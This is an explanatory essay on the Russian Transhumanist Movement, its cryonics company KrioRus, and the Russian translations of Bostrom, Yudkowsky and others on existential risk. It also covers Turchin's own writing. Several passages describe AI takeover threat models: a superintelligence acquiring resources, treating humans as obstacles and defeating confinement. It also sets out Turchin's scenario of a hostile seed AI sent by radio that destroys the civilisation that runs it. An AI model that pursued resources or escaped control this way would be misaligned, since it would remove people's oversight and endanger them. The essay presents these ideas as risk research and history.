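# Russian Transhumanist Movement translations and the Russian debate on superintelligence risk

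## What was the Russian Transhumanist Movement, and which ideas did it bring to Russia?

The Russian Transhumanist Movement (RTM; in Russian, Российское трансгуманистическое движение) is a small Moscow organisation that promotes transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human ability. A handful of enthusiasts started it in the early 2000s. Outsiders know them mostly for KrioRus, their cryonics company, which stores dead people or their brains in liquid nitrogen in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Members also translated the Transhumanist FAQ, a question-and-answer statement of transhumanism edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and papers by Bostrom and the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russian readers thus received both the promise of longer life and a warning that humanity might destroy itself,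 possibly by building a machine far more intelligent than people.

### The organisers

Alexey Turchin joined in 2007 and became the movement's specialist on global risks. He remembers Danila Medvedev, Valeria Pride, Igor Artyukhov and Igor Kirilyuk as its four organisers.

According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Danila Medvedev*, an admiring biography of a member of its own advisory board, Medvedev took a doctorate in finance in St Petersburg in 2002 and worked as an analyst before giving up his job for transhumanism. At the time, a search for the word in Russian produced three results, all irrelevant. He translated the FAQ in 2002 and soon afterwards *The Prospect of Immortality*, the book in which Robert Ettinger proposed cryonics. He became the group's public face, and in March 2007 he was one of several transhumanists who spoke in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, invited by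 the Liberal Democratic Party of Russia.

Pride runs KrioRus. In ForkLog's interview *Inside Russia's cryonics industry*, she described herself as a born immortalist who at about 15 filled a notebook with "Essays on immortality". Artyukhov, a biophysicist, is the company's director of science. According to Pride, he began storing the brain of the first Russian cryonics patient in 2003, before the company existed.

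Kirilyuk (1974–2022) cared most about "paradise engineering", the British philosopher David Pearce's programme for abolishing suffering through technology, and he translated Pearce's work into Russian. He was also well connected, and in *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) Turchin credits him with drawing the founders of KrioRus into transhumanism. Around 2013 Kirilyuk organised the first Moscow meeting on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. These accounts are tributes to a dead colleague and are probably generous, but Pride also remembers him as the community's chief communicator. KrioRus has his brain, and Turchin has built a chatbot in his likeness from some 4,000 pages of letters, scientific papers and recollections.

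Turchin was not a founder. He was born in Moscow in 1973 and studied physics and art history at Moscow State University, according to the biography *Alexei Turchin*. From 2010 he worked at the Science for Life Extension foundation in Moscow, according to the Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*. Medvedev had been a vice-president there a little earlier. People who wrote about the end of the world shared offices and employers with people who wanted to live for ever.

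### Founding dates and KrioRus

Turchin dates the start of the movement to about 2003. Cheremnykh and Gubanov (2024) give the same date in *Трансгуманизм как общественное движение* ("Transhumanism as a Social Movement"). They add that the movement grew up around the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences and the Russian Philosophical Society, and that its public work began with an immortalist website, Bessmertie ("Immortality"). The Lifeboat Foundation gives 2004, and an unsigned wiki article, *Russian Transhumanist Movement*, gives "circa 2005". The dates most likely differ because people met and ran a website for a year or two before they had an organisation.

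Sources also disagree about when KrioRus was founded. The Lifeboat Foundation dates it to May 2005. Pride told ForkLog that it began in 2006, at one of the life-extension seminars the group had been holding since the early 2000s, when those present realised that they wanted to be frozen and that American companies were too expensive and too far away. Eight of them found a Dewar (a large vacuum flask), rented a small space and registered a company. The two dates may refer to different events. KrioRus took its first patient in 2005 but had no liquid-nitrogen store until 2006, so the woman's relatives had to keep her brain in dry ice.

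Pride says the company now holds 106 people. Its owners have also had a much-publicised fight, and she told ForkLog that she is now the sole proprietor. The Lifeboat Foundation still describes Medvedev as chairman of the board.

### Size and leadership

The wiki article is also the main source for the movement's size and for complaints about how its leaders ran it, and its writer plainly dislikes the leaders. The article gives a figure of no more than 100 active participants, mainly in Moscow. But Cheremnykh and Gubanov rank the RTM second among transhumanist organisations by number of participants, behind only the World Transhumanist Association (now Humanity+), the international body that Bostrom and Pearce founded in 1998. They give no figure for the RTM, and their other figures contradict the ranking. They list more than 6,000 members for the World Transhumanist Association and 47,701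 for Russia 2045, a rival movement that the entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov launched in 2011, so the RTM cannot be second.

Olga Polyakova, a critic who wrote under her own name and was then a postgraduate philosophy student in Moscow, provides a little more evidence. Her *Социальные практики российского трансгуманизма* ("Social Practices of Russian Transhumanism", 2015) treats the RTM as the leading Russian transhumanist group until Itskov's appeared, with cryonics as its priority, and observes that Russian transhumanists worked mainly online. A few dozen people who turn up and a larger number who read the website would fit all three accounts. The lower figure is the better guess for the core.

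According to the wiki article, Medvedev and Pride were for years the only active members of the coordinating council, with no trace of an election. Medvedev allegedly defended this on the mailing list as "enlightened authoritarianism" and compared the movement to an ark whose passengers had to prove themselves worthy of a place. The leaders also allegedly responded to critics, including their own members, by digging up and publishing compromising material. An anonymous opponent wrote the article, so it is weak evidence for these claims, but the Lifeboat Foundation, a friendly source, also lists Medvedev as a council member continuously from 2004. The same opponent, who had no reason to invent praise for the RTM, concedes that it did much to popularise transhumanism in Russia in the 2000s, beginning with Medvedev's translation of the FAQ.

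The Harvard anthropologist Anya Bernstein first visited KrioRus in 2013, spent a year and a half among Russian transhumanists and published *The Future of Immortality* in 2019. An earlier researcher had found that American cryonicists were libertarian individualists who talked about cryonics in terms of investment and insurance, and Bernstein expected to find the same in Russia. Instead, as she told Eugene Kuchinov in *Anya Bernstein*, the Russians talked about kinship and care. They froze their relatives first, and their pets. Some thought the state should provide cryonics, like medical insurance, and were slightly embarrassed to be running a business.

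Bernstein also argues that Russian transhumanism has native roots in the ideas of Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century librarian who wanted science to resurrect the dead. Public Books' *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?* presents her argument as compelling. It is a good argument about the wish to defeat death, but it doesn't cover the analysis of machine intelligence, which the RTM took from English-language authors.

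### Why opponents of death worried about extinction

Transhumanists expect technology to become powerful enough to remake human beings, and anything that powerful can also do great harm. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* therefore concludes that risks have to be recognised and warded off in advance. The Russian Transhumanist Movement's mission statement, quoted by Cheremnykh and Gubanov, put it more starkly, saying that because "supertechnologies" might develop out of control, "either we do nothing and humanity perishes, or together we build a wonderful future".

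There is a selfish reason too. A frozen patient needs someone to top up the nitrogen for decades and then a civilisation able and willing to attempt the revival. Turchin's own strategy for immortality has a plan A (defeat ageing), a plan B (cryonics), a plan C (digital copies) and a plan D, which relies on the speculative idea that some version of each person always survives in a multiverse. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would finish the first three together. A book that he wrote with the businessman Mikhail Batin has the choice in its title: *Immortality or Global Catastrophe?*

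Only a few members of the movement, Turchin above all, were concerned with extinction. The transhumanists Bernstein met gave the distant future little thought. They reasoned that without life extension everyone now alive would certainly be dead within a century, so the first priority was to avoid dying. She thought they were naive about stability because they took it for granted that there would be electricity, working servers and somebody to pour the nitrogen.

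### Existential risk

Bostrom coined the term "existential risk". To define it, he sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person), then added probability as a third dimension (*Existential Risks*, 2002). A "terminal" harm kills its victims or permanently cripples their prospects, while people can recover from an "endurable" one.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
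|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. It is one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Unlike ordinary usage, this definition excludes a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover. It also covers outcomes in which nobody need die. Bostrom used "bangs" for sudden extinction and "crunches" for cases in which people live on but can never develop further. In a "shriek", a posthuman civilisation arises, but it is a very narrow and undesirable version of what was possible. In a "whimper", such a civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses everything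 that people value.

Bostrom thought existential risks needed separate study because humanity has learned to manage danger by trial and error, from epidemics, wars and accidents at power stations. That method fails when humanity cannot recover from the first error. He also did not require proof that a danger was real. When physicists exploded the first atomic bomb, some feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. This was in fact impossible, but given what they knew at the time, there was some chance of it, and Bostrom considered that enough to make the test an existential risk.

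"Badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth in Bostrom's list of bangs, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He ranked them roughly by probability but did not insist on the order. A superintelligence is an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field. In Bostrom's example, someone asks one to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills that person in the course of turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. The machine does what it was programmed to do, but its makers gave it a goal that left out everything else they cared about.

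### The argument for AI risk

An essay by Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, translated by Pavel Mokin, is the shortest full explanation available in Russian of why a machine would gain that much power and why it would not know better. Muehlhauser was then the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded. The essay lays out the reasoning in order, but it appeared about a decade after the RTM's first translations, so it is not evidence of what Russians were reading in 2003.

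Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Почему нам нужен дружественный ИИ* ("Why We Need Friendly AI"), begin by arguing that evolution happened to stop at human intelligence, far below the highest level possible. Machines already beat people at narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom see no obvious reason why the same could not happen in general reasoning. They consider machine consciousness irrelevant, since a system can steer events towards a goal without feeling anything.

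Control of the future might then pass from people to machines quite suddenly, for either of two reasons. One is a "computing overhang". If computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write, there will be a huge stock of hardware ready to run that software once somebody writes it. Copies could soon outnumber people and think thousands or millions of times faster. If hardware is the bottleneck instead, there will be no overhang.

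The other reason is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at making the next improvement. Once an AI is as good as its makers at designing AI, this process may quickly take it past the human level. The claim about speed is the weak part of the argument, because Muehlhauser and Bostrom do not estimate how much each round would add. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, the process could slow down.

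Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that intelligence and motivation are independent. Skill at finding effective plans can serve any aim, so a very intelligent machine could still aim to wipe out its makers. Expecting virtue to rise with intelligence treats the machine as a person, and virtue does not reliably rise with intelligence even in people, since there are clever scoundrels and decent people who are not clever. This argument shows only that a superintelligence with bad goals is possible. How likely one is depends on how engineers choose and instil its goals.

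Such a machine's independence becomes dangerous because, whatever its final goal, it will do better at achieving it if it keeps running, acquires resources and improves itself. An AI whose only purpose was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would therefore have a use for the resources people depend on, even if it hated no one. It might also correctly predict that people would object, and so treat them as an obstacle. By then, people might be no more able to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are with us.

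### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky calls the remedy Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals stay beneficial to people as it grows more capable. People have the advantage of building the machine, so they can influence its goals. Muehlhauser and Bostrom call the task of writing human values into those goals difficult but potentially solvable. A friendly superintelligence could do enormous good as well as avoid disaster.

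But the ancient Greeks, given the same task, would have built their own morality into the machine, presumably including slavery. Our morality is unlikely to be perfect either, so Muehlhauser and Bostrom favour giving the machine a procedure instead of a fixed list of values. It would work out what people would value if they knew more, were wiser and were more like the people they wished to be. This leaves room for moral progress, but it also requires the machine to tackle a problem that, as they admit, philosophers have worked on for decades.

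Muehlhauser and Bostrom consider the objection that developers could lock a dangerous AI away from the internet. They accept confinement only as an extra precaution, because it would require people to outwit a superhuman intelligence. Even if it worked, rival teams would soon catch up and might take less care, and a race between governments to be first would make matters worse. The roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested that people might learn to think of the robots that displaced them as their "mind children". Muehlhauser and Bostrom reply that not everyone would consider a family happy if the children killed and ate their parents, and that even somebody willing to make the sacrifice should want more from it than a planet of computers checking the Riemann hypothesis.

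They answer people who think it is too early to worry by arguing that commercial incentives favour speed over safety and that scientists are easily carried away. They quote Robert Oppenheimer, who led the making of the atomic bomb, as saying that researchers who see something technically attractive go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. In the meantime, they want work on several problems, including forecasting, slowing an arms race between AI developers, and learning how a system could keep its original goals while its understanding of the world changes.

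## Which texts were translated, by whom, and in what words?

RTM members made the first translations and published them online. Medvedev began with the Transhumanist FAQ, and Turchin later translated most of the papers about human extinction. In the 2010s volunteers continued the work, some through LessWrong, the English-language forum on rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded. A commercial publisher also released one book that decade. Hardly any of the online translations have their own date, and some have no named translator.

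### The Transhumanist FAQ

Medvedev probably translated the FAQ, since the admiring Lifeboat Foundation and the hostile wiki article *Russian Transhumanist Movement* both credit him with it. Only the Lifeboat Foundation dates the translation, to 2002. Bostrom dated version 2.1 of the FAQ October 2003 and called it a thorough revision of the 1999 version, with considerable new material, so Medvedev must have worked from an older text. However, Bostrom lists a Russian translation of version 2.1 among the publications on his website. Either somebody updated Medvedev's translation or Bostrom has listed an old translation under a newer original.

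Bostrom's *FAQ* entry on superintelligence (1998), a draft he sent to a mailing list, is probably close to the text Medvedev worked from. His definition of superintelligence covers social skills and general wisdom as well as scientific creativity. He left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and what it would run on, which could be a network of computers or a human brain with extra circuitry.

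In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) kept this definition almost unchanged. He distinguished "weak" superintelligence, which is a human mind running faster, from "strong" superintelligence, which is also qualitatively better. Speeding up a dog's brain, for example, would never turn it into a human one.

Bostrom also estimated how much computing power would match a human brain. He multiplied about 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 10 computer instructions per signal to get 10¹⁷ instructions per second. Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ from the human retina. IBM was then building a computer, due in 2005, that would perform about 2 × 10¹⁴. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, as most experts expected, computers would reach 10¹⁷ about 13 years after that. Bostrom thought the software was much harder to predict.

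Bostrom wrote that future technologies could cause human extinction. He listed nanotechnology, biological warfare, AI, nuclear war and the possibility of something nobody had thought of. He saw no threat to human existence in the AI systems of 2003 or their near-term successors, but thought a superintelligence indifferent to human welfare could wipe people out. An obedient one might be nearly as bad, because if it served only its programmers or the company that had ordered it, it could permanently shut almost everyone else out of the posthuman future. Bostrom gave openly subjective estimates of the total probability of existential disaster. He considered it unduly optimistic to put the figure below 20%, and had set the minimum at 25% in his 2002 paper.

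Russian readers in 2002 cannot have seen the passage on extinction in this form, because Bostrom cites a source from 2003 in it. They very probably learned from the FAQ what a superintelligence was, but it is less certain how much they learned about extinction.

Version 2.1 is also fairly hopeful, and someone who read nothing else would have concluded that superintelligence was a risk worth taking. Bostrom opposed a general ban on dangerous technologies, partly because less scrupulous groups would defy it. He preferred "differential technological development", holding back harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. He thought superintelligence especially worth promoting because it could help to control nanotechnology, but not vice versa. Yudkowsky helped to edit the whole document, and Bostrom recommends "friendly AI" in it, but only once machines approach human ability.

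### Turchin's papers on extinction

The Lifeboat Foundation's page *Alexei Valerievich Turchin* credits Turchin with every Russian translation on the foundation's website and lists five papers. The evidence is strongest for Bostrom's "Existential Risks", because the Russian text survives with Turchin's name at the end. That text is on a website about Sergei Kurdyumov and synergetics, the Russian study of self-organising systems, which suggests that existential risk interested some scientists. The paper gave Russian readers Bostrom's classification of disasters and a rule for acting on it, "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster.

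Bostrom's primer on the Doomsday argument introduced a statistical reason to expect extinction soon. Suppose that either 200 billion or 20 trillion people will ever live, and that both totals look equally likely beforehand. Someone picked at random has a one in two chance of being among the first 100 billion in the smaller case, and a one in 200 chance in the larger. People among the first 100 billion should therefore consider the smaller total much more likely. Bostrom considers the argument inconclusive, though not for any trivial reason.

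Max Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) discuss physics experiments that might destroy the Earth. An official report on the collider at Brookhaven in the United States had been reassuring. They objected that nobody can observe a planet's destruction from that planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They used data on the rate at which planets form to avoid this problem.

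Turchin's other two translations were of chapters that Yudkowsky wrote for the same book. In the chapter on AI, Yudkowsky (2006) argued at length that AI is a global risk, beginning with the warning that people conclude too early that they understand AI. Muehlhauser and Bostrom quote its remark that the machine neither loves nor hates you but can use your atoms for something else. The Kurdyumov site also has the English draft of this chapter. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) used psychological research to explain why people judge such dangers badly. One example is the tendency to estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which doesn't help people judge the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

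Both drafts are dated 31 August 2006, so Turchin translated them after that. He was still working on his book *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* when the Lifeboat Foundation wrote its page. Years later, Tatyana Sergeeva (2020), a master's student at Moscow State University, cited the AI chapter in Russian in a conference paper on Bostrom's philosophy.

Bostrom also lists a Russian translation of "Anthropic Shadow" (2010), which he wrote with Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg. They argue that people underestimate certain kinds of catastrophe because nobody would be around to observe a recent one. Turchin is an obvious candidate for translator, but nothing confirms it. The list has five works in Russian: the FAQ and four papers on extinction or how to estimate its probability. It has Polish, Portuguese and Spanish translations of "Transhumanist Values", in which Bostrom explains what is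 good about becoming posthuman, but no Russian one. The list is incomplete, but the Russian selection seems to reflect the interests of one man who cared most about catastrophe.

### Volunteers and a commercial publisher

Pavel Mokin's translation of "Why We Need Friendly AI" is on Bostrom's website, with Mokin's name on the first page. The year printed beside his name, 2014, is the English essay's date, so Mokin may have translated it later.

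The website for Muehlhauser's online book about the arrival of superhuman AI, intelligenceexplosion.com, is partly in Russian. Its bibliography page has a notice in Russian with an apology that the entry exists only in English. According to the site's records, the page dates from March 2013 and was last changed in October 2022. A list of English books hardly needs translating, so little can be inferred from this page about the rest of the translation.

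Volunteers also translated *Smarter Than Us*, a short book on machine intelligence by Stuart Armstrong. In an appeal titled *Russian native speakers wanted as editors (translating “Smarter Than Us”)*, the organiser thanked the translators and asked for new people to proofread the text before it became a "beautiful pdf". Applicants had to translate the synopsis as a test. A full draft clearly existed by then, but the appeal doesn't show whether the PDF was produced.

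Deku-shrub and Matyukhin write in *Lesswrong In Russian* that LessWrong's Russian readers have their own website, lesswrong.ru, and a couple of regular meetup groups. The site's contents go well beyond the older RTM translations. They include a Russian version of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 survey by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, with its long list of sources. Translation work was therefore still going on two decades after Medvedev started.

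The only commercially published translation is of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Sergeeva's bibliography gives the translator as S. Filin, the publisher as Mann, Ivanov and Ferber, and the year as 2016. LiveLib, a Russian book site, lists a 2015 edition from the same publisher with a different subtitle. This is most likely the same translation under a provisional title.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI would develop goals that conflict with ours and would win. Little, Brown published the book in New York. The Russian version of its official website translates the title closely, as *Если кто-то его сделает, все умрут*. The endorsements in the press kit are still in English, and the Russian website is not evidence that a Russian print edition exists.

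| Text and original date | Translator | Where the Russian appeared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist FAQ, ed. Bostrom (1999; revised 2003) | Medvedev, 2002 | Online | Lifeboat Foundation; the hostile wiki article agrees on the translator |
| Ettinger, *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) | Medvedev, 2003 | Unknown | Lifeboat Foundation |
| Pearce on paradise engineering | Kirilyuk | Unknown | Tributes to Kirilyuk |
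| Bostrom, "Existential Risks" (2002) | Turchin | Kurdyumov and Lifeboat sites | Surviving text with his name |
| Bostrom, "A Primer on the Doomsday Argument" (1999) | Turchin | Lifeboat site | Lifeboat Foundation; Bostrom's list confirms a Russian version |
| Tegmark and Bostrom, "How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?" (2005) | Turchin | Lifeboat site | The same |
| Yudkowsky on AI and global risk (draft 2006) | Turchin | Lifeboat site | Lifeboat Foundation; Sergeeva cites it in Russian |
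| Yudkowsky on cognitive biases (draft 2006) | Turchin | Lifeboat site | Lifeboat Foundation |
| Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, "Anthropic Shadow" (2010) | Unknown | Unknown | Bostrom's list |
| Muehlhauser's online book | Unknown | intelligenceexplosion.com | Partly Russian website |
| Muehlhauser and Bostrom, "Why We Need Friendly AI" (2014) | Mokin | Bostrom's website | Surviving text with his name |
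| Armstrong, *Smarter Than Us* (2014) | Volunteers | Planned as a PDF | Organiser's appeal for editors |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | S. Filin | Mann, Ivanov and Ferber, 2016 | Sergeeva's bibliography |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) | Unknown | lesswrong.ru | Surviving text |

### "Existential" and "global"

The translators had to find Russian words for ideas that were also new in English. Turchin's translation of "Existential Risks" shows how easily a defined term could stop matching its definition.

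Bostrom says in his main text that existential risks do not yet make any living creature suffer. In note 25 he allows an exception for anyone who might think that a good posthuman future has to include many of the people alive today. On that view, the 150,000 deaths each day are part of "an ongoing, potentially existential, disaster (a shriek)". In *Угрозы существованию человечества* ("Threats to the Existence of Humanity"), Turchin renders this as "потенциально глобальной катастрофы (скрип)", a potentially *global* catastrophe.

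"Potentially" hardly makes sense in the Russian, because Turchin has called the death rate worldwide a few words earlier, so the catastrophe is already global. In the English, the word leaves open whether the deaths permanently destroy much of what the future could have been. An existential risk in Bostrom's scheme has to be both global and terminal, and the Russian adjective conveys only that it is global.

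The note mattered to this audience because, if today's deaths are part of an existential disaster, the campaigns against ageing and extinction have the same purpose. The RTM could then pursue both without explaining how they fitted together. Bostrom used the same number in a talk where he put death first among humanity's three biggest problems, and the Russian text is on a Kazan medical university website. Turchin's note leaves out the connection between today's deaths and existential disaster.

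Elsewhere Turchin used words closer to the English than "global". In note 22 he translated "existential risks" as "риски существованию" (risks to existence), which is slightly odd Russian, and in the title he used the idiomatic "угрозы существованию" (threats to existence). Both phrases, however, suggest that the danger is simply death. The Russian title also mentions only extinction scenarios, leaving out the "related hazards" in Bostrom's title. A small group that used a superintelligence to impose its own values for ever might kill nobody, but Bostrom would still call the result an existential disaster. A reader guided by the Russian title would not expect the paper to cover such a case.

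Turchin had reasons to write "global" rather than "existential". "Экзистенциальный" probably made educated Russians think of Sartre, and Yudkowsky had used "global risk" in the titles of both his chapters. Turchin's own book has the subtitle *Risks of human extinction in the XXI century*, so by a global catastrophe he evidently meant the end of the species. Readers who saw the phrase without that subtitle could not have known this. By 2020 academics were using the borrowed adjective, and Sergeeva has "экзистенциальные риски" in her title.

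Bostrom's four kinds of disaster also changed in translation. Turchin translates "crunch" as "сужение", or narrowing, although narrowness defines a different category, the "shriek", in which people realise only a thin band of what was possible. He translates "shriek" as "скрип", the creak of a door. When he is stuck, he makes this clear by including the English. He renders "Unmixed blessings are hard to come by" as something like "pure grace seldom drops in for a visit" and prints the original after it. For "memetic" he uses the borrowed adjective "меметические", with the English word and a short explanation in brackets.

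Turchin did not introduce every difference himself. He seems to have worked from an earlier version of the paper, because some references differ, such as the volume and page numbers for the mousepox experiment, and he copied some misprints that are corrected in Bostrom's present version. The last sentence of Bostrom's note 18 is missing from the Russian, but the earlier version may not have contained it. The wording of note 25 could conceivably have differed too, although Bostrom's point depends on the word "existential".

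### Words for superintelligence

Russian has two nouns for superintelligence. "Сверхразум" (*sverkhrazum*) joins a native prefix to the word for mind or reason. "Суперинтеллект" (*superintellekt*) is a borrowing and matches "искусственный интеллект", the standard term for artificial intelligence. Mokin translates "machine superintelligence" as "машинный суперинтеллект", but his adjective is "сверхразумный", as in "сверхразумная машина" (superintelligent machine), perhaps because "суперинтеллект" does not easily form an adjective.

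The native word "разумный" means sensible or reasonable as well as intelligent, a meaning that Muehlhauser and Bostrom try to keep out of their argument. A "сверхразумная машина" that takes the resources people live on in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis therefore sounds a little like a supremely sensible machine doing something senseless. "Суперинтеллект" is uglier, but it suggests ability without good sense, which is what they meant.

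The Russian term for Friendly AI, "дружественный ИИ", is arguably better than the English. "Дружественный" describes a friendly country or easy-to-use software, while a person with a warm manner is "дружелюбный". Mokin writes of making the machines' goals "дружественными к нашим интересам" (friendly to our interests), which is close to Yudkowsky's meaning and less likely to suggest a cheerful robot. "Рекурсивное самоулучшение" is a literal translation of "recursive self-improvement". Mokin translates "computing overhang" as "вычислительный перевес" (computing advantage), which loses the image of unused hardware accumulating before the software exists to use it.

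The commercial publisher avoided choosing between the two nouns by translating the title of Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* as *Искусственный интеллект. Этапы. Угрозы. Стратегии* ("Artificial Intelligence. Stages. Threats. Strategies"). The publisher presumably chose "artificial intelligence" because more people would recognise it, but artificial intelligence already existed in 2016, unlike superintelligence. The term is also too narrow, because Bostrom had held since the 1998 draft of the FAQ that a superintelligence might be an enhanced human brain. His "paths" are alternative routes to superintelligence, while "stages" suggests steps along a single route.

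## What did Russian transhumanists themselves argue about superintelligence?

Most of the surviving argument comes from Alexey Turchin. Other RTM members debated on their mailing list and on LiveJournal, a blogging site, but too little of that discussion survives to show what the positions were or who held them. Few other members shared Turchin's concern with extinction, so his views may not have been typical.

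### The books of 2008 and 2012

Turchin published two books about the end of the world in 2008. One was a paperback, *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* ("War and 25 More Scenarios of the End of the World"). The other, *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, had closer links with the RTM. It was the second volume of "Dialogues about the Future", a series that Valeria Pride edited with I. V. Sledzevsky. In the same series that year, Pride and the historian Andrey Korotayev published a collection on new technology and human evolution, subtitled "The Transhumanist Project of the Future".

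Bostrom wrote a foreword to Turchin's book. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre he directed, lists the foreword as *Parenthetical Word* (2008). The Russian title was probably "Вводное слово", which means "parenthetical word" in grammar but "introductory remarks" at the front of a book. The foreword shows that Bostrom knew about his Russian translator's own work and was willing to lend his name to it, but not that he agreed with all of it.

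By "structure" Turchin seems to have meant the way disasters cause or worsen one another. He considers this idea crucial and says he tried to explore it in the book. Bostrom's 2002 paper instead sorts disasters mainly by how they end. Turchin once drew a causal map of all global risks, beginning with the start of evolution, but it had so many tangled elements that it was hard to read. He now thinks people can follow about ten elements at most.

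In later comments, Turchin says he expects great instability if several natural resources run out together while technology is accelerating. After a collapse, survivors might live by scavenging from the ruins instead of farming or manufacturing. Such an economy shrinks every year and suits warlords, and people learn few useful skills in it. He compares it to the former Soviet Union, where selling a factory for scrap could be more profitable than running it. He adds that guns would outlast the factories that made them, and that if 99% of people died but their dogs did not, the dogs would eventually hunt the survivors.

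None of these examples involves AI, but the same reasoning applies to it. The danger from a superintelligence would depend partly on what else was going wrong when people built it. A government losing a war, for instance, would probably have little patience for safety tests.

In *Futurology. XXI Century*, Mikhail Batin and Turchin (2012) present physical immortality or global catastrophe as the main dilemma that rapid technological progress creates. They argue that either could happen this century and that each person is responsible for which one does, and they wrote the book to make readers act.

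This slogan leaves out other possibilities. Ageing might prove too hard to cure and the catastrophe might never come, in which case people would go on dying at about 80. Or a small group might become immortal and rule everyone else for ever.

The choice also doesn't settle whether to hurry superintelligence or delay it, since a superintelligence might cure ageing or kill everyone. As a rough calculation, suppose that a superintelligence would end all deaths from the day it arrived. At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean about 55 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower that threshold, and so would any doubt about the cure. But an 80-year-old who cared only about his own survival would set it much higher,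 because he is much more likely to die during the extra year. So people who agreed about all the technology could still disagree about whether to wait.

### Hostile AI by radio

Turchin's most original argument concerns the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers listen for signals from other civilisations. Richard Carrigan had already asked whether such signals might need decontaminating. Turchin argued in "Is SETI dangerous?", which the Lifeboat Foundation quotes, that the danger is much greater than Carrigan thought if it is possible to create a "seed AI", a fairly simple program that can improve itself until it becomes far more capable.

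The attack starts when a civilisation that has built AI broadcasts some of the AI's source code into space. An ordinary computer virus wouldn't work, because it has to suit the machine it infects and the senders know nothing about ours. Turchin therefore has the message begin with video, which people would easily recognise because regular signals would mark the end of each line and picture, as in old television broadcasts. In the video, the aliens explain their language and promise great benefits to anyone who runs the code. After that, they could presumably describe the computer the program needs, and engineers on Earth could build or simulate one. The program then destroys the naive civilisation that runs it.

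A lot has to be true for this to work. Another civilisation must have existed early enough and near enough for its signal to arrive by now, and either that civilisation or its AI must be hostile. The seed must be short enough to send by radio without fatal errors. Finally, somebody has to run it. This is the easiest condition to believe, because any country with a large enough dish could receive the broadcast, and it would take only one greedy or desperate government tempted by a promise such as a cure for death.

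Timing is a more serious difficulty. The attack works only against a civilisation that can receive the signal but has not yet built a superintelligence that could recognise the trick. For humanity, that period began in the twentieth century and may not last much longer. The senders cannot know when a distant planet will reach this stage, so they might have to broadcast for millions of years to reach a vulnerable civilisation. It is also unclear what they would gain from destroying a civilisation they will never meet.

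Turchin calls the signals "space viruses", which suggests a fairly good answer to the problem of motive. If the program used each conquered planet to broadcast more copies of itself, it would spread without the original senders, and the signals that were best at spreading would become the most common. But somebody would still have had to send the first copy, and there is no evidence that anybody did.

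Even if the scenario is unlikely, it reveals a gap in Yudkowsky's programme. Friendly AI depends on people choosing the machine's goals, but an alien AI would arrive with its own. Careful engineering on Earth would offer no protection unless everyone also refused to run alien code. Turchin kept working on the idea and published a full version in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* in 2018.

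### Turchin in English

Turchin tried to translate *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* into English, but this didn't go well, so he began turning its contents into articles. In 2019 he also started a newsletter about Russia and existential risk for the researchers whose work he had once explained to Russians. He said he wrote it in English because 90% of his Russian friends could read English and probably knew most of the news anyway.

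In the first issue, Turchin (2019) argued that Russia is prone to technological catastrophes because it has advanced technology, poor management and a high tolerance for risk, and is trying to catch up with the West and China militarily. He put its rate of air and car accidents at ten times that of developed countries. Yet most of the work on preventing existential risk happens in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and even the best policies there may not help if a catastrophe starts elsewhere.

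The accident figures are reasonable evidence about how Russia maintains and regulates dangerous machinery, so they would matter for, say, the risk of a leak from a biological laboratory. They are weaker evidence about the risk of a Russian superintelligence, which also depends on whether Russia can build one. Turchin himself has drawn attention to a Russian failure in AI. The software company ABBYY spent 30 years and $100 million on a model of language, using hundreds of linguists, then closed the project because the result could not compete with transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots.

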